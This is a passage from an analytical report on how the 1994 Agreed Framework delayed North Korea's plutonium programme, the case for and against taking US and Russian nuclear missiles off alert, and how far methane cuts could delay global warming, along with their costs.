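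The freeze held for eight years. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that the small reactor could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, so the freeze prevented the production of roughly 48 kilograms, enough for six to nine bombs. The two large reactors together could have made about 275 kilograms a year. If both had been running by 1998, they would have added enough for well over 100 bombs by the end of 2002. That is an upper bound, because North Korea suffered an economic collapse and a famine in the 1990s and might not have finished the reactors on time.

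The halt in building the two larger reactors was also the part of the gain that lasted. The building sites decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never completed either reactor, but it could restart the small one within weeks.

The United States spent about $400 million, mostly on oil. South Korea and Japan paid most of the roughly $1.5 billion spent on the new power reactors, which were about a third complete when work stopped. Critics objected to rewarding a government for breaking its treaty obligations. The agreement also postponed a full accounting of the plutonium North Korea had made before 1992, which the CIA thought was enough for one or two bombs.

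### The collapse of 2002 and the test of 2006

During the freeze, North Korea obtained centrifuges from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment work. This broke its pledge not to enrich uranium, made to South Korea and reaffirmed in the Agreed Framework. In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korean officials about this and came away believing that the officials had admitted it. North Korea denied that they had.

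The agreement collapsed within three months. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty in January 2003 and restarted its small reactor. By mid-2003 it said it had reprocessed the stored rods. On 9 October 2006 it tested a bomb with a yield of less than a kiloton. US officials concluded that the bomb had used plutonium.

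The agreement collapsed over uranium enrichment, but North Korea's first bomb used plutonium, the route the agreement had frozen. The CIA had warned in 2002 that a centrifuge plant might make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year by mid-decade. Outsiders first saw a plant in November 2010, when North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. Defenders of the agreement can argue that Washington gave up a working limit on plutonium over an enrichment effort that was still years from producing a bomb. Critics can answer that North Korea had shown it would not keep its word, and that a longer freeze would have given it time to complete the uranium route.

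Without the agreement, North Korea could have reprocessed the rods by 1995. From 2003, it took a little over three years to go from reprocessing to a test. At the same pace, it would have first tested a bomb in about 1998, eight years before it actually did. This probably overstates the gain, because North Korean engineers could work on bomb designs during the freeze and might have needed longer in the 1990s. If the CIA was right about the older plutonium, North Korea may have been able to build a crude bomb before 1994, in which case the agreement limited the size of the arsenal but did not delay the first weapon. And if the alternative in 1994 was an American attack, the agreement also avoided that attack, a benefit that comparing bomb dates does not measure.

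### What makes displacement likely

A delayed weapons programme can change route only if it has the means to pursue another one. Fuhrmann observes that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had a single main nuclear facility, so Israel could delay either programme by destroying one site. Syria, whose reactor North Korea had helped to build, is not known to have started again. The Arms Control Association article attributes such a result to a lack of the scientific capacity to rebuild. Iraq had oil money, trained physicists and foreign firms willing to sell it centrifuge technology, and North Korea had help from Khan.

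The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that an attack is most likely to discourage a state early in its programme, when starting again looks too expensive, and most likely to backfire against a state that can already produce bomb material. Iraq fits this pattern poorly, because its programme was rudimentary before the raid, according to the CIA, yet Saddam was willing to spend far more on it afterwards.

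Because of that willingness, motive matters as well as means. In August 1981, State Department intelligence analysts warned that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in a bomb, in an assessment quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). North Korea's case is less clear, since it sought centrifuges while it was receiving oil and had not been attacked. It may have wanted a fallback in case the United States broke its word, as the promised reactors were running years late, or it may never have meant to give up the bomb. Displacement can occur even when a slowing measure doesn't increase the motive, as long as the old motive remains.

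In both countries, inspectors were watching the route that had already closed. They checked the ruins of Osirak and the seals at Yongbyon, but had no right to search the rest of the country. American bombing in 1991 also missed several Iraqi nuclear sites that the United States did not know about. Only inspectors with authority to go anywhere in the defeated country could find and dismantle the rest. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives its inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work, but North Korea has never accepted it.

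## Taking nuclear missiles off alert to give leaders more time

The United States and Russia have thousands of nuclear weapons and keep hundreds of them on missiles that crews can launch within minutes. De-alerting means changing nuclear forces or procedures so that launching a weapon takes longer. This would give a president who receives a warning of attack more time to find out whether it is real before ordering retaliation.

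### The minutes between warning and impact

A land-based missile flies between Russia and the United States in just under 30 minutes. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis subtract the time US forces need to launch, which is 2 minutes for missiles in silos and 12 for those on submarines. That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for crews at the warning centres to detect the attack and judge its size, for commanders to reach the president and explain the options and their consequences, and for the president to decide. Brown and Lewis cite an estimate by the disarmament group Global Zero that the president would have at most 12 minutes for that decision.

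Christopher Ford, a former US official for nuclear nonproliferation, reaches a similar figure in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010). He assumes that about 20 minutes would remain after warning officers briefed the country's leaders. Sending the order and igniting the missiles would take 5 to 10 of those minutes, leaving about ten for the decision. Missiles from a submarine near the coast would arrive sooner and leave less time.

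The deadline comes mainly from missiles in silos. Russia knows where the US silos are, so the US would have to fire those missiles before Russian warheads landed, which is known as launching on warning. Missiles cannot be recalled after launch. A submarine hidden at sea could fire hours or days later, but a president might still feel pressed to act at once for fear of being killed or losing contact with the forces. US governments have kept the option of launching on warning while denying that they rely on it. Bruce Blair, the best-known advocate of de-alerting, argued that the official policy matters little, because leaders with vulnerable command centres would have strong reasons to launch early anyway.

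In January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. It set off Russia's early-warning system, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to order a nuclear launch, but he did not order one. Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, report the view that the system worked as it should, because Russia noticed a launch and raised its readiness in case it was an attack. Others saw a narrow escape. Ford quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan on this "catch 22 of close calls", in which people can read the same incident as evidence that the safeguards work or that they have only been lucky so far.

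The United States has also had false alarms. In 1979 someone loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning. Staff have so far recognised every false warning before a president had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But these cases are too few to show how small the risk is, especially in a crisis, when leaders would be more likely to believe a warning.

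To prevent a launch on a false warning, a delay needs to be only slightly longer than a missile's flight. If Russia's missiles had needed an hour to launch during the 1995 alarm, Yeltsin would have had to wait, and within half an hour it would have been clear that no warheads were coming. Longer delays, of hours or days, would serve other purposes, such as consulting allies, identifying the attacker or negotiating.

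### The stand-down of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took all US strategic bombers off alert. Until then, some crews had been ready to take off within 15 minutes. Bush also stood down 450 Minuteman II missiles, which the United States was due to eliminate under START, an arms treaty signed that July. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would take Soviet bombers and 503 land-based missiles off alert and put the bombers' weapons into storage. The two leaders set up no inspections to check these parallel promises.

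According to Bailey and Barish, missile crews took a few days to remove control panels from the Minuteman II launch centres and fit safety switches at the launch sites. They later removed the warheads and missiles, and destroyed the last silo at the end of 1997. The bombers stayed in service but did not return to routine alert. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2012) that US crews would need a few days to load nuclear weapons onto the bombers.

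Kristensen and McKinzie regard the 1991 stand-downs as proof that de-alerting is practical and safe. Ford finds them a weak precedent, because both sides mostly stood down weapons they no longer needed and kept powerful missile forces on alert. Ford's description fits the Minuteman II, which was about to be scrapped, but it fits the bombers less well, because both countries kept them.

Britain offers a better precedent, because the weapons involved were not surplus. In 1998 it announced that its missile submarines, which by then carried its only nuclear weapons, would need days of notice to fire instead of minutes. But a submarine on patrol is hard to find whether or not it can fire quickly, and Britain was also protected by an ally with missiles on alert. The change is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the United States and Russia both took their silo missiles off alert.

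### From new orders to stored warheads

Brown and Lewis would first change the president's instructions to the military. US forces now prepare to carry out a small number of planned operations very quickly. Under the new instructions, they would plan and exercise assuming that retaliation would take place over days, after the president had confirmed the size and origin of the attack. This change would be cheap and require no agreement with Russia, but missiles would stay on alert, so a frightened president could still order an immediate launch.

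In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded the joint US-Canadian organisation that watches for missile attacks, proposes giving presidents an extra option. A president who was unsure about a warning could order retaliation to begin a few hours later. Submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving silo missiles would carry it out. The president would cancel the order if no attack came, but it would go ahead if the president was killed.

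Winnefeld argues that an uncertain president who currently sees only two choices can make either of two disastrous mistakes, launching at a false alarm or failing to answer a real attack. A delayed order protects against both. It could go wrong if a president gave the order on a false warning and then either the whole command system failed or the president became incapacitated with no successor at hand. Winnefeld considers the odds minuscule. That may be too optimistic, because if the cancellation failed to reach just one submarine, its crew might launch and start a war.

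In *The End of New START*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation, proposes dividing US and Russian nuclear weapons into tiers by how quickly they could be launched. Several hundred warheads would remain ready for prompt launch, others would need days or perhaps weeks, and the rest would need longer. The two countries could begin by taking a percentage of their missiles off prompt launch within three to five years, with the aim of ending prompt launch worldwide within a decade. Until then, the tiers would limit how many weapons a mistaken order could launch, but they would not give a president more time to decide as long as any silo missiles remained on alert.

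Only physical changes would make an immediate launch impossible. Technicians could pin open a safety switch in each silo, which would cut the missile off from launch signals. They could also cover the silo with several metres of soil, or remove the missile's guidance system or warheads. In a critique written at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Bailey and Barish note that crews could reverse some of these steps within hours. They also suspect that a determined government could quickly clear blocked silo doors with explosives.

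| Measure | Time added before a launch | Could a president still launch at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Aim missiles at the open ocean, as the US already does | Minutes at most | Yes |
| Plan for retaliation over days | None physically; days if the president follows the plan | Yes |
| Order a delayed response that can be cancelled | A few hours, if the president chooses it | Yes |
| Divide weapons into tiers | None for several hundred warheads; days, weeks or longer for the rest | Yes, with the warheads still on alert |
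| Pin open safety switches in silos | Up to several hours | Not with those missiles |
| Remove warheads and store them elsewhere | Many hours, days or longer | Not with those missiles |

### The danger of a race to re-alert

Critics mainly fear that both sides would rush to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis. Ford sets out the reasoning, which comes down to four steps:

1. In a serious crisis, each side fears that war will find its missiles unready, so it begins to re-alert them.
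2. The other side sees this, cannot tell a precaution from preparation for an attack, and does the same.
3. Whoever finishes first can, for a while, destroy weapons that the other side has not yet made ready.
4. Each side therefore has a reason to finish first, and then to strike before the other catches up.

The usual comparison is with 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on winning quick victories before Russia had fully mobilised. If the critics are right, de-alerting would give leaders more time after a warning of attack but less time earlier in the crisis, when diplomacy might still work. The danger would also rebound just as the two sides came closest to war.

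The Obama administration accepted this argument. Obama had promised during his campaign to work with Russia to take missiles off "hair-trigger alert", but his administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy concluded that lower alert rates could give an adversary a reason to attack before re-alerting was complete.

Kristensen and McKinzie call the argument a "straw man". Both countries already plan to raise their readiness in a crisis by sending more submarines to sea and loading bombers, and an opponent could mistake those steps for preparations to attack. Kristensen and McKinzie are right that the present arrangement carries the same kind of risk, but this does not rule out that de-alerting would increase it. Ford answers that leaders who always have some missiles ready feel less need to raise their readiness in a crisis.

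The Federation of American Scientists' *New Report*, a summary of Kristensen and McKinzie's study, argues that a re-alerting race that took three months would be much better than one that took three hours. Three months would give diplomats far more time, but it would also give one side longer to build a lead over the other, so a slow race is safer only if a lead brings little advantage.

The argument therefore depends most on the third step. If each country kept enough weapons that the other could not destroy, finishing first would bring little advantage and neither would have a good reason to strike. Kristensen and McKinzie argue that the two countries can arrange their forces this way, even if many missiles are off alert and easy to hit. They add that none of the steps taken since 1991 proved destabilising, but this is weak evidence because neither country has gone through a serious crisis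 with its main missile force off alert.

### Whether submarines make prompt launch unnecessary

Some kinds of de-alerting would make weapons easier to destroy. Bailey and Barish point out that if the United States moved its warheads to a few storage sites, an enemy would need only a few weapons to cripple the US ability to retaliate. Submarines would lose their main advantage if they had to return to port, or meet a supply ship, to collect warheads.

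Kristensen and McKinzie reply that a submarine has to be hidden at sea but doesn't have to be ready to fire within 15 minutes. They cite a US Defense Department report which found that the United States, mainly because of its submarines, could still hit a significant number of important Russian targets after a Russian first strike, even one aimed at American leaders. They conclude that the silo missiles don't need to be on alert either, as long as the submarines are safe.

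The crew of a surviving submarine still needs orders, however, and Blair thought the command system was the weakest part of both countries' forces. He concluded that governments should make quick launches physically impossible. Ford agrees with much of Blair's diagnosis but would instead protect the command system and improve missile defences, so that leaders could safely wait. Both want presidents to be able to wait until after an attack to respond. If orders might not get through by then, Ford's measures have to come before Blair's, because a president who could neither launch early nor reach the submarines later might be unable to retaliate.

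The case for relying on submarines is also weaker for Russia. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that in 2012 Russia had more than 85 percent of its alert warheads on land-based missiles and only two submarines on alert, while the United States had four or five submarines on alert, with about 540 warheads. Taking only land-based missiles off alert would therefore reduce Russia's alert force much more than that of the United States. To even this out, Andreasen suggests in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time* that both countries keep their submarines at the edge of their missiles' range or just beyond it. A submarine beyond that range would have to sail closer before firing. But each country would have to trust the other about where its submarines were, because they are designed to stay hidden.

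The United States could take its own missiles off alert without Russia, but that would not directly prevent a false alarm in Moscow. A Pentagon advisory board made this objection in 1998, when the main worry was Russia's warning system. Sharing information about missile launches was a more direct remedy. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that year to consider a joint centre for doing so, but the two countries never opened one.

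### Checking that missiles are off alert

Inspectors could count warheads as they went into storage, but Bailey and Barish argue that the inspectors could not be sure a country had no spare ones to put back on its missiles. A switch inside a silo would be almost impossible to monitor, even with constant surveillance.

Ford notes that better monitoring might itself start a race to re-alert, because each side would see the first signs of the other's re-alerting at once. If neither side could see much, each would have a reason to keep some missiles secretly ready. The worst case might be that both cheated and each believed the other had not. One side might then attack an enemy it thought unable to respond, and the enemy would fire back with its hidden missiles.

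In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (2001), Thomas Karas of Sandia National Laboratories, another US weapons laboratory, tried to find a measure that would avoid all these problems. It had to be affordable, inspectors had to be able to verify it, and both sides had to need about the same time to reverse it. It also could not make forces more vulnerable overall or interfere with arms reduction talks. No measure convincingly met all five criteria, but Karas added that how strictly to apply them depends on how one weighs nuclear deterrence against the dangers of high alert. Several measures looked promising for weapons that the two countries were going to eliminate anyway.

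Taking missiles off alert has some benefits even without verification. If the United States pinned open the switches in its own silos, an American president could not launch those missiles in response to a false alarm, whether or not Russia believed the switches were open. Verification matters for reassuring the other side and persuading it to do the same. A country that cheated would gain little advantage over one with enough weapons safely at sea to retaliate.

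### The Institute for Defense Analyses study

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of the benefits and risks of giving presidents more time to decide. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, interviewed 33 experts, held a workshop and ran two exercises based on imagined crises. Its report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), concluded that the United States should keep its ability to launch promptly.

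They thought the least likely reason for a quick decision was a sudden Russian attack on US nuclear forces, which would leave a president only minutes to respond. A president would more likely face a limited nuclear strike during a regional war, with hours or days to respond. The president might also have to decide whether to destroy an enemy's weapons before the enemy could use them. In all these cases, they argued, the ability to act quickly helps deter the enemy, and failing to act in time could be a grave mistake.

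They objected that de-alerting could lead to a race to put missiles back on alert, and that crews would lose skill if they no longer practised for a launch at any moment. They accepted that nuclear war by mistake was a valid concern, but thought advocates often overstated the risk. They also saw little evidence that Russia or China feared a surprise American attack, because both kept most of their mobile missiles at base and most of their submarines in port. De-alerting would be much more attractive if Russia took part, but Russia had shown little interest.

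Chambers and colleagues instead recommended giving presidents more usable time through practice, better intelligence about enemy preparations, and communications that could survive an attack. Senior advisers had rarely rehearsed a nuclear decision, and might spend scarce minutes learning the procedures. Better radars and satellites would gain only seconds or minutes, even if they detected a large missile attack perfectly.

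Rehearsals cost little and would help under any alert policy. The study's case against de-alerting is weaker. The team acknowledged that many of its conclusions were subjective, and it did not estimate the probability of either a mistaken launch or a re-alerting race, so its comparison of the two risks rests on judgment. Its interviewees included many current and former officials from the institutions that run the present system. The team also described US forces as highly survivable, with little pressure to launch silo missiles early in most circumstances. If so, the United States would lose less by giving up prompt launch than the study's firm rejection of de-alerting implies. The remaining benefit of prompt launch would be that a Russian planner could never count on destroying the missiles in their silos.

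### Alert forces in 2026

The three governments publish little about their alert levels, so any account of 2026 relies on outside estimates, some of them old. Karas's figures imply that the United States had about 2,330 warheads on alert in the late 1990s. According to Kristensen and McKinzie, it had about 920 by 2012, and Russia had about 890. The American total fell mainly because the country had fewer land-based missiles and put fewer warheads on each. The missiles were no slower to launch, and the share of land-based missiles on alert rose from 85 percent to 98 percent.

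The number of warheads on high alert has changed little since 2012, when Kristensen and McKinzie's total, which included Britain and France, was 1,940. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that about 2,100 were on high alert worldwide in January 2025, nearly all of them American or Russian. New START, the treaty that capped the two countries' deployed strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had never limited how quickly they could launch, but its inspections, which stopped in 2020, would have been a natural starting point for verifying that missiles had been taken off alert.

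China has been moving towards being able to launch its nuclear missiles faster. In 2012, Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that it had no warheads on alert, because it stored them apart from its missiles. Andreasen notes that in April 2021 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that China was developing the ability to launch on warning. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. Chinese leaders may therefore face the same pressure as American and Russian leaders to fire before an attack lands. An agreement between only the US and Russia would now leave out a third country where a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

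## Cutting methane to slow warming in the next decades

Cutting methane could postpone a given level of global warming by several years, far longer than the minutes, hours or days a leader would gain from taking missiles off alert. Methane is the main ingredient of natural gas. It escapes from wells, pipelines and coal mines, and it forms in the stomachs of cattle, in flooded rice fields and in rotting waste. Past methane emissions account for about 0.5 °C of today's warming, roughly half as much as carbon dioxide, according to *Acting rapidly to deploy readily available methane mitigation measures by sector* (Ocko et al., 2021). Climate scientists group methane with soot, ground-level ozone and some refrigerants as short-lived climate pollutants, because they stay in the air for days to a few decades.

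### Why a methane cut acts quickly

A tonne of methane in the air traps roughly 100 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide. But chemical reactions break methane down after about ten years on average, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Methane's warming therefore depends on how much people emit each year, and carbon dioxide's depends on how much they have emitted in total, as the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather explains in *Using a 20-year period for comparing methane to CO2* (The Climate Brink, 2026). If emissions of both stay flat, methane's contribution to warming stays about the same while carbon dioxide's keeps growing.

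Let E be the methane people emit each year, τ the average time it lasts and M the amount of it in the air. Then

dM/dt = E − M/τ

and M settles at Eτ. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), in its *Global Methane Status Report 2025*, puts human emissions at 352 million tonnes in 2020. If these continued and each tonne lasted ten years, the air would hold about 3,500 million tonnes of human-made methane. After a 30 percent cut, that would shrink to about 2,500 million, with 63 percent of the fall in the first ten years and 86 percent in the first twenty.

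People emitted about 43 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025 (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*). Every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, so current emissions add about 0.19 °C a decade. After a 30 percent cut, they would still add 0.14 °C a decade.

| Years after a lasting 30% cut | Warming avoided by cutting methane | Warming avoided by cutting carbon dioxide |
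|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 °C | 0.06 °C |
| 20 | 0.13 °C | 0.12 °C |
| 30 | 0.14 °C | 0.17 °C |
| 50 | 0.15 °C | 0.29 °C |
| 100 | 0.15 °C | 0.58 °C |

These figures are rough. They are calculated as if both cuts happened instantly and emissions then stayed constant, and they leave out the oceans' slow response, which would delay part of methane's effect.

The gain from cutting methane lasts only as long as the cut. Cael and Goodwin (2023), in *Global methane pledge versus carbon dioxide emission reduction*, compared a 30 percent methane cut that builds up over the 2020s and ends in 2031 with a 21 percent carbon dioxide cut that would prevent as much heat from being trapped over 20 years. In their model, the methane cut reduced warming by up to 0.06 °C more in 2034, but this advantage was gone by about 2057. Nothing builds up during a methane cut the way susceptible children did for RSV, so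 when the cut ended, warming would return to its old path without overshooting it, and nearly all the time gained would be lost.

Cael and Goodwin find that a lasting methane cut would reduce warming more than a carbon dioxide cut for over a century, with an advantage of about 0.2 °C in the 2050s. That advantage looks too large, since UNEP expects a somewhat larger methane cut to avoid only about 0.2 °C of warming in total. Hausfather, using the same 20-year weighting, finds that carbon dioxide cuts reduce warming more after about 40 years. The results differ partly because Hausfather holds the yearly cuts constant, while in Cael and Goodwin's main scenario the carbon dioxide cut shrinks as emissions fall later in the century.

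### From degrees to years

Estimates of avoidable warming start from different assumptions. UNEP's *Global Methane Assessment* (2021) found that cutting methane emissions by up to 45 percent, or 180 million tonnes a year, by 2030 would avoid nearly 0.3 °C of warming by the 2040s. A third of that cut would come from measures not aimed at methane, such as renewable energy and less food waste (UN News, *Cut methane emissions to avert global temperature rise, UN-backed study urges*, 2021).

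Ocko and colleagues estimated that existing technology could cut methane emissions in 2030 by 57 percent from the level then forecast, and avoid about 0.25 °C of warming by 2050. They used the most optimistic estimates for each sector, applied them worldwide and left out political obstacles. Their plan also began in 2020, so it is already behind schedule. In its 2025 report, UNEP is more cautious about what technology can do by 2030 and expects to avoid 0.2 °C of warming, averaged over 2040 to 2070.

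Dividing these figures by the current rate of warming gives the delay in years. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 °C a decade.

| Estimate | Cut in 2030, compared with the forecast | Warming avoided around mid-century | Delay at 0.27 °C a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2021 | 45% | Nearly 0.3 °C | About 11 years |
| Ocko and colleagues | 57% | About 0.25 °C | About 9 years |
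| UNEP, 2025: every technical measure | 36% | 0.2 °C | About 7 years |
| UNEP, 2025: governments' present plans | 11% | Up to 0.06 °C | About 2 years |

The warming rate is uncertain. Across Forster and colleagues' range of 0.2 to 0.4 °C a decade, avoiding 0.2 °C of warming would gain between five and ten years. The cooling from each tonne of methane cut is also uncertain. Ocko and colleagues estimate less cooling from a larger cut than the 2021 assessment does. At their ratio of cooling to methane cut, UNEP's full set of measures would avoid only about 0.15 °C, or five to six years of warming.

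The delay gained by cutting methane also depends on the level of warming, so a single number of years can't describe it. At the current rate, warming passes 1.5 °C around 2030, when even a rapid programme would have had little effect, so the delay is close to zero. Warming passes 2 °C around 2048, and avoiding 0.2 °C by then would move that date to about 2056.

The conversion also assumes that warming continues at today's pace. If carbon dioxide cuts slowed it to 0.1 °C a decade, avoiding the same 0.2 °C would delay warming by 20 years. If warming stopped altogether, methane cuts would lower the peak temperature, preventing some levels of warming instead of delaying them. The delay applies only to temperature, and carbon dioxide would keep making the oceans more acidic on the original schedule.

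### What the measures cost

UNEP's 2025 report lists the cuts that existing technology could make by 2030 and what they would cost each year. Dividing one by the other gives an average cost per tonne of methane:

| Source | Possible cut (million tonnes a year) | Average cost per tonne | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas production | 56 | $120 | Capture vented gas, repair leaks, plug old wells |
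| Coal mining | 27 | $400 | Drain gas before mining, burn off methane in ventilation air |
| Gas networks and refineries | 11 | $7,300 | Repair leaks, replace pipes |
| Rice | 10 | $200 | Let fields dry out between floodings |
| Solid waste | 8 | Saves $800 | Separate food waste, capture gas from landfills |
| Digestion in livestock | 7 | $4,900 | Selective breeding, feed additives |
| Wastewater | 5 | Saves $500 | Treat it in closed tanks and use the gas |
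| Burning of crop waste | 5 | $0 | Enforce bans |
| Manure | 3 | $700 | Collect the gas in digesters |

The averages understate the value of both breeding and waste measures, because much of their effect comes after 2030. Buried waste, for instance, keeps releasing methane for decades.

The whole programme would cost $127 billion a year, but the cost per tonne varies widely. UNEP classes 83 percent of the cuts as low-cost, meaning less than $1,000 per tonne of methane. Together these cuts would save $8 billion a year, because operators could sell or use the gas they captured. The last 22 million tonnes would cost about $135 billion, or more than $6,000 per tonne, mostly for gas networks and livestock.

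Estimates of how much of the methane cut would pay for itself differ widely. Ocko and colleagues attribute 24 percentage points of their 57 percent cut, or about two-fifths of it, to measures with no net cost. In UNEP's figures, the groups of low-cost measures that save money add up to about 13 million tonnes, a tenth of the total. UNEP averages cheap repairs with expensive ones within each group, so its figures leave out some repairs that would save money. Ocko and colleagues counted oil companies' voluntary promises as free, assuming that companies would promise only what suited their business. The share also depends on the price of gas.

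Methane helps form ground-level ozone, which damages lungs and crops. UNEP estimates that the full programme would prevent more than 180,000 early deaths a year by 2030, and values the benefits to health, harvests and outdoor work at over $330 billion a year. The low end of its uncertainty range is about half that figure, which would still exceed the cost. Few other ways of slowing a hazard come so close to paying for themselves, yet investors and governments spent only about $13.7 billion a year on methane cuts in 2021 and 2022.

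### The Global Methane Pledge and measured emissions

The European Union and the United States launched the Global Methane Pledge at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in 2021. Its members aim to cut the world's human-caused methane emissions by at least 30 percent from their 2020 level by 2030. In all, 159 countries and the European Commission have joined, but the pledge sets no targets for individual countries. China, India and Russia, three of the five largest emitters, have not joined. Members produce 57 percent of emissions, so if emissions elsewhere stayed constant, members would have to cut their own by more than half.

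Methane emissions have risen by a few percent since 2020, despite the Global Methane Pledge to cut them. UNEP projects that under existing laws they will be 5 percent above the 2020 level by 2030. If governments carried out everything in their climate plans, emissions would fall by up to 8 percent. A study by Im and colleagues, summarised in NewClimate Institute's *Global Methane Pledge* (2026), estimates that current commitments would cut emissions by 10 percent. Either decline would be the largest on record, exceeding the 7 million tonnes a year reached around 1980, but the pledge would still miss its target by about 20 percentage points.

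UNEP also reports some progress. Its forecast for methane emissions in 2030 is 14 million tonnes lower than the one it made in 2021, though only partly because of climate policy. Slower growth in the production and use of natural gas lowered the forecast by 17 million tonnes, and new waste rules in Europe and North America lowered it by another 4 million, while wastewater raised it by 7 million.

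All these totals are calculated, mostly from the number of cows, wells or landfills and the methane each typically emits. Forster and colleagues note that emissions in national inventories tend to be lower than those scientists infer from measurements of the air. Surveys close to the source also keep finding large unreported emissions, especially from fossil fuels. A government that undercounts its leaks could therefore report a cut that does not appear in measurements of the air.

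It is also hard to judge the pledge by the amount of methane in the air, which depends on more than human emissions. Methane rose extremely fast in 2020 and 2021, when tropical wetlands were probably emitting more and the COVID-19 lockdowns may have reduced hydroxyl, the chemical that removes methane from the air. If wetlands keep emitting more as the climate warms, people will have to cut their own emissions further to get the same result.

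Satellites are more useful for finding individual large leaks. UNEP runs a system that alerts governments and companies to them. By the time of UNEP's 2025 measurement report, they had responded to only about 12 percent of the alerts, up from 1 percent a year earlier. The report, summarised in IISD's *UN report calls for scaling action on methane through data-driven solutions*, calls for both governments and companies to act faster on such data.

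### Whether early methane cuts buy time

In *Short-Lived Climate Pollution*, Pierrehumbert (2014) argued that early cuts in methane and soot bring little benefit until carbon dioxide emissions are close to zero, and that the climate ends up permanently warmer if they replace carbon dioxide cuts to any significant extent. Pierrehumbert therefore rejected the idea that early cuts give more time to control carbon dioxide, and hoped the analysis would remove "one of the grounds for procrastination on CO2" (UChicago News, *Reducing C02 emissions must be priority in mitigating climate change, study says*).

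Ocko and colleagues found that waiting until 2040 to cut methane would leave the world about 0.2 °C warmer in 2050 than acting at once, but that the difference would nearly disappear by 2100. Acting early therefore gives people several cooler decades. How much this matters depends on the value one places on those decades, when people could build flood defences, breed hardier crops and suffer fewer heatwaves.

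Delays in cutting carbon dioxide are harder to reverse than delays in cutting methane. If progress on methane led governments to begin phasing out carbon dioxide ten years later than they otherwise would, the delay would add about 430 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and 0.19 °C of warming. That warming would cancel almost the entire gain from UNEP's full programme and last for centuries. At current emissions, the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C will run out in about three years, according to IGCC, the project that produced the 2026 climate indicators.

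When a single target covers both methane and carbon dioxide, cuts to one can easily replace cuts to the other. Companies and governments often express methane as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, counting a tonne of methane as about 80 tonnes over 20 years and about 30 over a century. Several companies are considering investing in methane cuts as part of their climate goals, but The Climate Brink's *Super pollutants are trendy, but we should be careful* warns against using such cuts to offset carbon dioxide.

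Hausfather calculated the effect on temperature of cutting methane for 20 years instead of an "equal" amount of carbon dioxide. With the 20-year figure, a company or state that makes this swap gets 1.3 times as much cooling in 2050 but only 15 percent as much in 2100. With the 100-year figure, it gets 3.6 times as much in 2050 and 40 percent as much in 2100. New York's climate law uses the 20-year figure, and Hausfather objects that this treats harm a century from now as worth about 2 percent of the same harm today. The Howarth Lab (2026), a research group at Cornell University, defends the law and has urged the state's governor to leave it intact.

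Supporters of the 20-year figure worry about tipping points, thresholds beyond which ice sheets or forests might change irreversibly. Hausfather replies that many of these depend on how long the world stays above a threshold. He also argues that the danger will be greatest when warming peaks, which will not happen until the second half of this century even with ambitious cuts. By then, today's methane cuts will matter little unless people have kept them up. Hausfather proposes separate targets for methane and carbon dioxide, which would prevent such swaps and still let governments cut methane early.

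Even with separate targets, the methane and carbon dioxide programmes could still compete for money and attention. Lynch (2022) welcomed the methane pledge but warned that it would do harm if it drew effort away from carbon dioxide. The risk to budgets looks modest, since UNEP's full methane programme would cost about 6 percent of what the world spent on climate measures in 2023. Cutting one gas can also help cut the other. Climate Analytics' *The Global Methane Pledge and 1.5°C* points out that much of both gases comes from fossil fuels, so closing a coal mine reduces both. Political attention is harder to measure, and no study cited here establishes whether the pledge has weakened action on carbon dioxide.

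### The warming that air pollution hides

*Mitigating climate disruption in time* (Dreyfus, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that the world needs to cut methane as well as carbon dioxide, because cutting carbon dioxide alone will hardly slow warming at first. Burning coal and oil also releases sulphur, which forms tiny particles, or aerosols, that reflect sunlight but fall out of the air within days or weeks. When a power station closes, the cooling from its aerosols soon ends, while the carbon dioxide it has already emitted stays in the air.

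Dreyfus and colleagues estimated that aerosols were offsetting 1.15 °C of warming in 2015. They also modelled a rapid move away from fossil fuels with no other measures. In that scenario, the world warmed by 0.37 °C a decade from 2020 to 2040, compared with 0.36 °C under little climate policy. Methane cuts would make up for some of the aerosol cooling lost during those decades as fossil fuel use falls.

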